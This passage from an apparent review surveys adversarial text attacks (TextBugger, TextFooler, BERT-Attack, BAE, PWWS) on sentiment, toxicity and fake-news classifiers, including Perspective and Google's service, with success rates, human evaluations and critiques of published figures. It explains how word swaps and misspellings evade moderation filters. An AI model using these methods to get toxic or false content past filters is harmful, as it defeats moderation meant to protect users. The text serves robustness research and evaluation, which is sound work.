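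Six edits changed the CNN's label for a review from negative with 99.8% confidence to positive with 81.0%, and one of them only changed "no" to "No". The example doesn't show how much the capital contributed, but Li and colleagues found that capitalisation was common in their attacks on both their own models and the online services. *Perturbations in the Wild*, by Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), notes that Perspective and Google's sentiment service were case-sensitive, so they treated a spelling like "democRATs" as a different word from "democrats". The version of BERT that Le, Lee and colleagues attacked ignores case, so such an edit has no effect on it.

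### Examples made on another model

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can send the victim classifier dozens of texts and read its confidence scores. To test the attack without that access, Li and colleagues took the texts TextBugger had made against each of their own three models and gave them to the other classifiers.

| Dataset | Success on the model attacked | Success on other classifiers |
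|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 86.6–95.2% | 14.5–31.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 82.1–92.7% | 16.5–39.5% |
| Toxic comments | 82.5–94.8% | 21.5–54.3% |

Even the highest of these rates may overstate the attack's success, because Li and colleagues don't say whether they excluded texts that the second classifier would have mislabelled anyway. Microsoft's service mislabelled 32.5% of the unaltered Rotten Tomatoes texts, and its highest transfer rate, 39.5%, is not much higher. The 54.3% rate comes from ParallelDots, which mislabelled 27.6% of the unaltered comments. The evidence from Perspective is the clearest, because it made almost no mistakes on the originals but mislabelled between 23.1% and 38.1% of the adversarial texts generated against other models.

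An attacker who can't query the target should therefore expect about one text in four to work, without knowing in advance which ones. Those odds are poor for somebody trying to get a single post past a filter, but a spammer with a thousand posts might be content with about 250 getting through, and can see which ones worked by checking which stay online.

Newer methods produce examples that transfer more often. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for synonyms that fool a weighted combination of four models, repeats the search with different weights to vary the results, and sends the ten most promising versions of each text to the target. On 100 Yelp reviews, at least one of the ten versions fooled Google's service 75.3% of the time and Alibaba's 64.1%. Two older methods that also combine several models reached no more than 18.6% on either service with the same number of tries.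 The low transfer rates of 2018 therefore reflect how the examples were made and do not show how safe a service is when it hides its scores.

### Did the altered texts keep their meaning?

Li and colleagues tested this with 297 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They drew 500 original and 500 altered texts from IMDB and the toxic comments, and every altered text had fooled a classifier. Three workers labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, and marked any words that looked suspicious or out of place. No worker labelled more than 20 reviews, and the study produced 3,177 valid annotations.

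Readers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. With samples of this size, the 0.6-point gap could easily be due to chance, although a real drop of two or three points is hard to rule out. Nearly all the mistakes in both groups were on a few ambiguous passages. These results are good evidence that the edits did not change the correct label.

The study is weaker evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because nobody asked the workers whether it had. A reader can tell that a 216-word review is negative even if ten of its words are illegible. The study did not include the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, where one word matters much more. Some edits that passed as synonyms are plainly not synonyms. To fool Perspective, the program changed "hell" to "helled", and to fool the LSTM it changed "sexual" to "sexual-intercourse" in front of the word "relations".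 A reader would still call both comments toxic, but the first now contains a word that doesn't exist and the second is no longer grammatical.

The automatic similarity scores don't establish that TextBugger preserves meaning either. Almost 90% of the altered IMDB texts from the white-box attacks scored at least 0.9 for similarity to the original. Le and colleagues object that sentence encoders learn from correctly spelled text, so their scores mean little for strings such as "mor0ns". In their later comparison, readers thought misspellings collected from real posts kept the meaning better than TextBugger's.

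The workers noticed 30.1% of the errors that TextBugger had added, compared with 38.0% of those already in the texts. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits are inconspicuous, which is reasonable for a single edit but not for a whole text. If a reader has a 30% chance of spotting each edit, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one is about 66% in a text with three edits and 97% in a text with ten. Inserted spaces were the easiest to notice, and a zero in place of an o was much easier to notice than a 1 in place of an l. Replaced words were the hardest to notice, as expected for real words. They are also the edits most likely to change the meaning, so a low detection rate alone does not show that an edit is good.

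A moderator who reads many comments could also notice TextBugger's misspellings because most of them would probably be unfamiliar. Le and colleagues generated every misspelling that TextBugger can make of about 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. Only 7.1% of the misspellings appeared.

### The services since 2018

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. In 2022 Le and colleagues flipped 80% of the labels from Google's sentiment service with misspellings taken from real posts, and 86% when they also used TextBugger's edits. Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* list a preview of a new sentiment model, built on the company's language model PaLM, in August 2023 and no changes after that.

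In the most recent test of TextBugger, Liu and colleagues allowed it 100 queries per text, and it flipped 17.5% of Google's labels on Yelp reviews, compared with 70.1% on IMDB reviews in 2018. It flipped 56.5% on Alibaba's service, which the 2018 paper did not test. The query limit could account for much of the fall at Google. With the same limit, TextBugger flipped only 16.4% of an LSTM's labels on IMDB reviews, whereas in 2018, with full access to a model of the same type and no query limit, it flipped 86.7%. Liu and colleagues' own attack flipped 75.3% of Google's labels, so it is hard to argue that the service had become robust.

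The 2018 figures for the other large sentiment services appear to be the latest for this attack, so it is unclear whether misspellings such as "terrib1e" would still work against them. Amazon still sells sentiment analysis through Comprehend. It closed three other Comprehend functions to new customers in April 2026 and states that the rest of the product is unaffected (AWS, 2026). Microsoft will retire sentiment analysis from Azure on March 31, 2029. IBM shut down its Natural Language Classifier, one of the five toxicity services attacked, in August 2022, but Natural Language Understanding, the Watson service in the sentiment tests, still has a current programming reference.

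Perspective changed the most, though most of the change was not visible to outsiders. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads bytes instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, partly because users evade such vocabularies with misspellings and emojis. On English comments from the service's own traffic, it scored 0.977, slightly below the 0.982 of a rival fixed-vocabulary model, and its main gains were in other languages. That year, Le and colleagues attacked Perspective with their mix of real misspellings and TextBugger's edits, and its precision on toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.12.

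Those numbers can't be compared with the 60.1% from 2018, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The service also processed only the first 501 characters of each text, which its documentation didn't mention. If that limit already applied in 2018, edits past that point couldn't have affected the score.

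Recent studies tested Perspective for other weaknesses. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, put "not" in front of toxic words and found that the service still gave phrases like "not an idiot" high toxicity scores. This makes a harmless comment look toxic, which is the reverse of TextBugger's aim. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services, including Perspective and Amazon Comprehend. All five missed hate speech that avoids slurs and flagged posts that argue against hatred, but the audit didn't include deliberate misspellings.

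It will soon be impossible to repeat the 2018 attack on Perspective directly, because the service closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study the service. An attack like TextBugger can't use these scores, because it needs scores for the new texts it generates as it runs.

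## TextFooler and BERT-Attack: replacing whole words

A spelling checker can undo much of what programs like DeepWordBug do. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review that DeepWordBug altered to read "a special plcae in my herat". A checker would restore "place" and "heart" before the text reached the classifier, and the attack would fail. A correctly spelled synonym gives the checker nothing to correct, so researchers turned to replacing whole words. Their attacks are still used to test defenses. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which introduces a way to detect altered text, tests against four word-replacing attacks and leaves out misspellings because spelling checkers often filter them easily.

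Readers can recover "terrible" from "terrib1e" but not "expensive" from "cheap", so an attack that replaces whole words has to find replacements that keep the meaning. The main attacks differ mostly in where the replacements come from. TextFooler uses word vectors, PWWS uses a dictionary, and BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model.

### How TextFooler works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. Like the black-box version of TextBugger, it needs only the classifier's confidence scores, and it ranks words by deleting them one at a time and measuring the fall in confidence. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's score. This can affect the ranking only when there are three or more labels, because with two it just doubles the scores of words that were already at the top.

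TextFooler drops stop-words from the ranking and works through the rest in order of importance. For each word it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours among a set of word vectors, keeping only those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text and discards those that lower the sentence similarity too far, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
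4. If any of the remaining candidates changes the label, it uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it uses the one that most lowers the confidence and goes on to the next word.

Unlike TextBugger, TextFooler checks similarity before it chooses a replacement, so it can discard an unsuitable candidate and still try the others. If several replacements change the classifier's prediction, it picks the one that keeps the text closest in meaning to the original, rather than the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most.

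### Counter-fitted vectors

The first step would go badly wrong with ordinary word vectors, which often place opposites close together, such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" or "east" and "west". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, developed a way to correct existing vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They define the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and move the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three costs:

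- **Antonyms:** max(0, 1 − d) for each pair, which pushes the two words apart.
- **Synonyms:** d for each pair, which pulls them together.
- **Original neighbours:** max(0, d_new − d_old) for each pair of words that started out close, which discourages them from drifting apart.

If two antonyms start with a cosine of 0.8, their distance is 0.2 and their penalty is 0.8. The penalty falls to zero only when the vectors are at right angles (cosine 0). TextFooler requires a cosine of at least 0.7, so it could then no longer offer one of these words as a replacement for the other. The third penalty preserves the information that the original vectors captured from large amounts of text, including information about words in neither list.

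Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words common in film subtitles. Before the correction, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set. Individual human raters averaged 0.78.

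Some errors remained, with "bride" and "groom" still counted as too similar, as were "dinner" and "breakfast". Each word also has a single vector for all its senses. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that a program choosing synonyms this way may therefore replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". Jin and colleagues found similar mistakes in their own results, such as "testify" replacing "show" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money.

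### A sentence worked through

TextFooler altered this sentence from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Jin and colleagues published only the original and final versions, so the order of the steps and all the scores below are invented.

An LSTM labels the sentence negative with confidence 0.95. TextFooler scores each of the 12 words by deleting it in turn, then drops the stop-words "the", "in", "are" and "from". Of the eight words left, "contrived" scores highest at 0.24, followed by "totally" at 0.12 and "situations" at 0.07.

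The neighbours of "contrived" include "engineered", "artificial" and "contrivance". The last is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter removes it. Neither of the others changes the label, so the program keeps "engineered", which lowers the confidence most, to 0.78. It then replaces "totally" with "fully", which lowers the confidence to 0.61.

Two candidates for replacing "situations" change the label. "Predicaments" lowers the confidence to 0.39 with a sentence similarity of 0.84, and "circumstances" lowers it to 0.47 with a similarity of 0.90. TextFooler chooses "circumstances" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The LSTM now gives a positive label to a sentence about characters "cast in impossibly engineered circumstances" who are "fully estranged from reality". "Engineered" is a milder criticism than "contrived", but the sentence is still plainly negative.

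### What TextFooler achieved

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The Rotten Tomatoes snippets averaged 20 words, the IMDB reviews 215 and the fake-news articles 885.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | CNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
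| IMDB | CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Fake news | CNN | 96.7% | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| Fake news | LSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| Fake news | BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

Much of the attack's success came from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the Rotten Tomatoes snippets but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The adversarial examples transferred poorly between models. On IMDB reviews that fooled one of the three classifiers, the other two were still between 74.9% and 90.2% accurate.

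TextFooler's success rate depends heavily on how strict its filters are. One altered review that passed the filters changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", for which "negative" is arguably the correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, values they had chosen with the help of human raters, and added a grammar checker. The share of BERT's labels that TextFooler flipped fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 86.6% to 10.6% on Rotten Tomatoes. They also report TextFooler's original word threshold as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues report 0.7, so it is unclear which value produced the published results.

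Loose filters also explain why TextFooler appeared to beat an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best ones. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's filters, the genetic search flipped 95.0% of BERT's labels on Rotten Tomatoes and TextFooler's flipped 91.1%. TextFooler's advantage was that it needed only 77 queries per text, compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

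### BERT-Attack: replacements that fit the sentence

TextFooler's word vectors ignore the sentence around a word. Masked language models use that context, because they are trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the surrounding words. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used BERT's word predictions to attack classifiers, including ones built on BERT itself.

BERT-Attack ranks words by replacing each with BERT's mask token and measuring how far the classifier's raw score for the correct label falls. Using raw scores avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1, which can make an important word look unimportant. The attack can change only a set percentage of the top-ranked words.

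BERT-Attack finds replacements by giving BERT the sentence with no words hidden and taking the most probable predictions at each position. Li, Ma and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving "cat" visible makes BERT more likely to predict related words. Leaving every word visible also lets BERT produce candidates for all positions by processing the text only once.

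BERT splits rare words into pieces, so replacing them takes more computation. BERT-Attack combines the candidates for each piece and uses BERT to find the most plausible combinations. With 50 candidates per piece, a word in three pieces has 125,000 combinations. Przybyła and colleagues left this step out of their benchmark because it was too slow for long documents.

The program then goes through the words in order of importance and tries the candidates for each. It stops as soon as a candidate changes the label. If none does, it keeps the most damaging one and moves to the next word. It doesn't check parts of speech or sentence similarity during the search.

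The table compares the two attacks on the same BERT classifiers.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Fake news | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Fake news | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler while changing fewer words and using about a third as many queries. But against an LSTM on IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 10.2%, while TextFooler reduced it to 0.3% by changing about twice as many words.

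BERT-Attack can choose a word that fits the sentence but changes its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "the food was good", where a masked language model may well suggest "bad". BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only in sentiment tasks. In other tasks, nothing prevents it from choosing an opposite, a different number or another name. In BODEGA, for example, it changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" and a film's year from 1986 to 1987. It still came first on three of the four BODEGA tasks.

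The examples that Li, Ma and colleagues published show the same problem. In one, "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", which is a different claim. In another, from a film review, the attack replaces "highly" in "highly recommend" with "inordinately", which keeps the verdict but is not something a reviewer would write. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model's candidate replacements sometimes include antonyms or unrelated words.

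### BAE and PWWS

BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, also takes its candidates from BERT, but it hides the word first and can insert new words as well as replace existing ones. It filters all candidates by sentence similarity and also filters replacements by part of speech. In one example, "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. On IMDB, BAE cut BERT's accuracy from 85% to 46% when it could only replace words, and to 16% when it could replace a word and insert another beside it. TextFooler cut it to 32% in the same test.

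PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. For each word, it finds the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence. It multiplies that drop by a weight based on the word's saliency, which is how much confidence falls when an "unknown" token replaces the word. It then replaces the highest-scoring words first, so it starts with words that matter to the classifier and have an effective synonym. On IMDB, PWWS cut an LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% by replacing 3.4% of the words.

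PWWS also replaces names, places and numbers with others of the same type, choosing the one that appears most often in texts with a different label. In a film review, it changed the rating "1/10" to "7", and the classifier labelled the review positive with 90% confidence. The rest of the review is scathing, so the correct label is probably still negative, even though the swap changed the reviewer's rating. In a news article, a similar swap could make a true report false.

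Each source of synonyms therefore has its own typical error. Human ratings in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) showed that taking a masked language model's top 48 or 50 suggestions does not work without a further check on word similarity, and that WordNet's synonyms often have the wrong sense for the sentence. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), people asked to label altered reviews gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, 74.8% of PWWS's, 71.1% of BERT-Attack's and 55.4% of BAE's. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, goes back to counter-fitted vectors for this reason and uses BERT-Attack's method only for words without such vectors.

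### Why the fake-news classifiers held up better

TextFooler left the fake-news classifiers with accuracies of 16–19%, higher than on any other kind of text it attacked. The difference is large for the CNN and the LSTM, which got almost every altered IMDB review wrong, but small for BERT. TextFooler flipped about 80% of BERT's correct labels on news articles, compared with 85% on IMDB reviews.

Jin and colleagues report that it was easy to make real news look fake with TextFooler, but much harder to make fake news look real. This difference matters more to a propagandist than the averages, which combine both directions. The paper gives no separate figures and says only that the result matches intuition. If half the articles were fake and the attack flipped the label of every real one, an overall success rate of 80% would mean that it flipped 60% of the fake ones.

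Length is an obvious explanation. An article of 885 words contains many more clues than a snippet of 20, and TextFooler changed about 104 words per article to fool BERT, compared with 13 per IMDB review. But a long text also gives the attacker more words to choose from, and in BODEGA long partisan articles were among the easiest targets. Przybyła and colleagues point out that news articles repeat themselves, so changing a word or two rarely affects the overall message. The same repetition may make the label harder to flip.

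BERT-Attack's results indicate that a few words carried much of the decision in most articles, rather than many words each contributing a little. BERT-Attack changed about ten words in an average article, the same number as in a review a quarter as long, and left BERT with a lower accuracy than TextFooler did. TextFooler's synonyms must have been poor substitutes for the words that mattered. This may be because BERT-Attack can replace a name with any other name that fits, while TextFooler is limited to near-synonyms from a vocabulary of film subtitles. Neither paper tested whether this explains the difference.

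The dataset may be part of the explanation. The articles came from a Kaggle contest, and all three classifiers scored 99.9% on the full test set of about 2,000 articles, which is suspiciously high for a task that is hard for people. That score allows only two or three errors, yet the LSTM mislabelled about 60 of the 1,000 articles drawn from the same set before any attack. Jin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

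Such high scores can arise when real and fake articles come from different sources and differ in ways unrelated to truth. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audited a widely used fake-news corpus, possibly not the one Jin and colleagues used, and found that the "subject" field alone was enough to determine every label. Jin and colleagues used only titles and article texts, but a simple linear model given only those in the audited corpus still reached an F1 score of 0.99. Removing duplicate articles and removing the tags that name the source each lowered the score by less than one point, so most of the difference between real and fake articles lay in other features.

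If the Kaggle classifiers recognised real news by the style of a few outlets, that could explain why the attack was better at making real articles look fake than at making fake ones look real. Replacing words can easily remove the marks of an outlet's style, but synonyms for the words in a fake article will seldom add them.

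## First tests on fake-news detectors, 2019 to 2021

A detector that recognises professional news by its style should also accept false news written in that style. Zhou, Guan and colleagues tested this in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) by putting factual errors into real articles. Two studies from 2021 instead used the usual kind of attack, running TextBugger and similar programs against fake-news detectors.

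### Changed facts in an unchanged style

The victim in 2019 was Fakebox, a ready-made detector that gives separate scores to an article's title, text and web domain. It labels a text "impartial" if the score is above 0.6, "biased" if it is below 0.4, and "unsure" in between. Zhou and colleagues took real articles that Fakebox had labelled impartial and edited them by hand in three ways:

- **Distorting a fact.** "12 people were injured in the shooting" becomes "24 people were killed in the shooting".
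- **Swapping subject and object.** "A gangster was shot by the police" becomes "A policeman was shot by the gangster".
- **Confusing causes.** The editor links two unrelated events, or cuts the parts of a story that don't suit the message. In one example, the Boy Scouts' decision to admit gay members becomes the cause of a condom policy that dates from 1992.

These edits turn true news into false news, so the detector fails if its answer stays the same. With TextBugger, the detector fails if its answer changes. If x is the original text with correct label y, x′ the edited text with correct label y′, and F the detector, the two kinds of failure are:

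TextBugger: y′ = y, but F(x′) ≠ F(x)

Zhou and colleagues: y′ ≠ y, but F(x′) = F(x)

Zhou and colleagues also call their texts adversarial examples, though they don't meet the usual definition. They are much easier to make than standard adversarial examples, because the editor doesn't have to find the words that matter to the detector and needs only one query, to confirm that the original article passes.

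A detector can do well on one of these tests for the same reason it does badly on the other. If a program gave every text the same label, TextBugger could never change that label, but the program would also miss every changed fact. Training a detector to ignore small changes in wording could likewise make it worse at detecting a change from "injured" to "killed".

The edits hardly changed Fakebox's scores. In an article titled "Is the GOP losing Walmart?", replacing every "Walmart" in the text with "Apple" lowered the score by 0.0073. Swapping subject and object didn't change the score, and Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the word counts staying the same. If so, the score didn't depend on word order, at least for these edits.

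The test for confused causes mixed an article about Walmart (score 0.7151) with one about local politics in Cleveland (0.7652). The mixture scored 0.8585, higher than either. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a mixture of two true articles is incoherent but doesn't necessarily state anything false, so "impartial" might still be the right label.

Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that Fakebox had low accuracy on the edited articles, but they give no accuracy figure and don't say how many articles they edited. The evidence consists of a few examples. They did measure how Fakebox handled the 6,335 unedited articles in the dataset, about half of them real:

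| | Impartial | Biased | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | 1,159 | 1,477 | 535 |
| Fake news | 537 | 2,184 | 443 |

Fakebox classified 52.8% of the articles correctly and 31.8% incorrectly, and gave an uncertain result for the rest, although an earlier report had put its accuracy above 95%. It labelled more real articles biased than impartial. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the real articles it rejected often contained words such as "terror", "prison" and "Trump", or came from amateur writers. It also accepted 17% of the fake articles before they were edited.

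As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest checking an article's claims against a publicly editable database of recent events. They call this a straw man solution and point out that attackers could edit the database too.

### How often do detectors notice?

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, trained BERT on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers, and on a Kaggle set of news articles from the 2016 US election campaign. They then made three kinds of edit and counted how often the label changed.

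| Edit | Should the label change? | LIAR model | Kaggle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate sentences | Yes | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Replace a politician with one from the other party | Yes | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove words such as "totally" | No | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The negation test is a little unfair to the detectors. Flores and Hao assume that an ideal detector would give a text and its negation opposite labels, but a fake article with ten false claims doesn't become true when a script adds "not" to some of them. The script also misses some sentences. The test with politicians' names is cleaner, because Flores and Hao kept only real statements that a different name would make untrue. For example, they replaced Donald Trump's name in one statement to get "Elizabeth Warren threatens to cancel Berkeley federal funds".

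The Kaggle model labelled 98.8% of unedited texts correctly but failed to detect 96% of the wrong names. The LIAR model changed its label for more of them, but it labelled only 57.5% of unedited texts correctly, so a changed label is weak evidence that it had detected the error. Both models passed the third test, but Flores and Hao note that this may be simply because the models respond to very little.

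### Four attacks on four kinds of network

In *All Your Fake Detector are Belong to Us*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2021) used the TextAttack library to run TextBugger, DeepWordBug, TextFooler and PWWS against fake-news detectors built on four kinds of neural network: a multilayer perceptron, a CNN, a recurrent network and a hybrid of the last two. They trained the networks on three datasets, which Batool, Canino and colleagues (2024), in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems*, identify as LIAR, a Kaggle fake-news set and ISOT. Ali and colleagues call the setting black-box, though all four attacks need the detector's confidence scores.

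Ali and colleagues also varied the detector's size, the loss function used in training and the input length, which is the number of words the detector processes before it cuts the text off. Longer inputs generally made the detectors harder to fool, presumably because each altered word then counts for less. In BODEGA, long partisan articles were among the easiest targets, but its tasks differ in much besides length. Ali and colleagues' result is better evidence about the effect of length because they varied it deliberately.

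Ali and colleagues' other main finding, that recurrent networks are more robust than the other three kinds, is less well supported. Batool and colleagues summarise the same study as finding CNNs the most robust, closely followed by recurrent networks, which contradicts the study's abstract. TextFooler's earlier test on fake news showed almost no difference between a CNN and an LSTM. None of the four designs is a transformer, the type of network BERT uses, so the ranking doesn't help anyone choose among BERT-style detectors.

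The same seven researchers later worked on detecting attacked texts. When an attack changes as little as possible, the words' measured contributions to the label tend to add up to an unusually high total. *Con-Detect* (2023) uses this total as a warning sign. It cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0% in the best case but only to about 70% in the worst, where the attacker needed twice as many queries and had to alter 50% more words.

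### Nine attacks on false statements

In *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021) attacked only false statements and counted an attack as successful when the detector labelled the altered statement true. The statements came from Untrue.News, a search engine that collects fact-checked claims, and most were a sentence or less.

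They trained three detectors, RoBERTa, BERTweet and Flair, to tell true statements from false ones. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained longer on more text, and BERTweet is a similar model trained on tweets. Flair builds its word vectors by processing text character by character. The F1 scores were 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.84 for BERTweet and 0.71 for Flair.

Koenders and colleagues then drew about 40 false statements and attacked them with recipes from TextAttack. They used some attacks already described and three others, IGA, PSO and CheckList. IGA and PSO search for combinations of synonyms, IGA with a genetic algorithm and PSO with a particle swarm (a group of candidate texts that move towards the best ones found so far). CheckList changes names, places and numbers, and expands or contracts forms such as "isn't". The table gives the share of all statements whose classification each recipe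 flipped, along with the correct average and the one that Koenders and colleagues published.

| Recipe | BERTweet | RoBERTa | Flair | Correct average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% | 92.5% | 66% | 81.2% | 81.17% |
| IGA | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70.0% | 70% |
| PWWS | 77.5% | 77.5% | 50% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 77.5% | 87.5% | 24% | 63.0% | 63% |
| BAE | 67.5% | 60% | 60% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
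| PSO | 67.5% | 70% | 46% | 61.2% | 68.33% |
| TextBugger | 57% | 75% | 37% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| Pruthi's typos | 28% | 37.5% | 18% | 27.8% | 27.83% |
| CheckList | 20% | 7.5% | 2% | 9.8% | 9.83% |

Four of the published averages are wrong, apparently because some figures are in the wrong rows. The 62.5% listed for TextBugger is BAE's average, and the 68.33% listed for PSO is PWWS's.

The errors affect one conclusion. Koenders and colleagues write that the four most successful attacks all replace whole words, but with the correct averages DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, comes fourth. They also report an average of 76.87% for attacks on words and 55.21% for attacks that use characters or a mixture. The first number doesn't follow from their table, and for the second they counted BAE as a mixed attack, although it works only with whole words. The corrected averages are 59% and 49%,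 a gap too small to show that replacing words works better, especially as CheckList lowers one average and Pruthi's typos lower the other.

### What 40 statements can show

TextAttack skips the statements that the detector had already labelled true, because they needed no attack. Leaving them out gives the share of correct labels that an attack flipped. Each rate is quite uncertain because there are so few statements, so the table adds a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of statements that the published percentages imply.

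| Recipe | BERTweet | RoBERTa | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100% (90–100%) | 95% (83–99%) | 92% (78–97%) |
| DeepWordBug | 91% (77–97%) | 90% (76–96%) | 33% (20–50%) |
| TextBugger | 68% (51–81%) | 77% (62–87%) | 59% (39–76%) |

TextBugger's three rates now differ much less than the original 57%, 75% and 37%, and chance could explain the remaining differences. Flair had looked more robust partly because it had missed more false statements before the attack. After TextBugger's attack, BERTweet still caught 28% of the false statements, RoBERTa 22.5% and Flair 26%. These figures come from the columns of failed attacks in Koenders and colleagues' paper. Batool and colleagues object that the paper doesn't show how the attacks affect a detector's actual performance, but the figures partly show this.

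DeepWordBug had a success rate of 33% against Flair, compared with about 90% against the other two detectors. Koenders and colleagues attribute Flair's resistance to the way it uses context, but BERT-style models use context too. A better explanation seems to be that Flair reads single characters, so it doesn't break a misspelled word into unrelated pieces. That would also explain why Flair had little protection against TextFooler, which uses correctly spelled words. DeepWordBug accounts for over a third of the difference in average success rate between Flair and BERTweet, and nearly half of the difference between Flair and RoBERTa.

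The recipes probably ran on different samples, because the share of statements that a detector mislabelled before the attack varies between recipes, from 2.5% to 20% for RoBERTa and from 2.5% to 15% for BERTweet. Most of Flair's percentages are whole even numbers, which fit samples of 50 statements better than 40. In most of the tests on RoBERTa, the detector had labelled 39 of 40 false statements correctly before the attack. If it caught false statements at the 83% rate of its overall score, it would do that well in only about one in 200 samples. RoBERTa may have leaned towards answering "false", or some of the statements may have come from its training data. Koenders and colleagues don't say which part of the dataset they drew from.

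### The overall rate of 65.15%

Koenders and colleagues sum up their results in one success rate. For each detector they compute

S = (1/a) · Σ s_i / (s_i + f_i)

where a is the number of recipes, and s_i and f_i are the successes and failures of recipe i. This gives 72.45% for BERTweet, 68.22% for RoBERTa and 54.77% for Flair, and the average of the three is 65.15%. The arithmetic is correct, and the misplaced rows don't affect it.

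In their conclusion, however, they describe 65.15% as the share of sentences whose label they could change. That figure is an average over 27 tests, some with very weak attacks, and it depends on which recipes they included. It would be 78% without Pruthi's typos and CheckList. An attacker could use only TextFooler, which flipped an average of 95.5% of the correct labels across the three detectors.

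That figure is surprising because Jin and colleagues had earlier found it hard to pass fake news off as real with TextFooler. The length of the texts may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues attacked whole articles, while a single sentence gives the detector little evidence besides the few words under attack. Koenders and colleagues didn't attack true statements, so their results don't show whether making true statements look fake would have been even easier.

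### Would the altered statements fool anyone?

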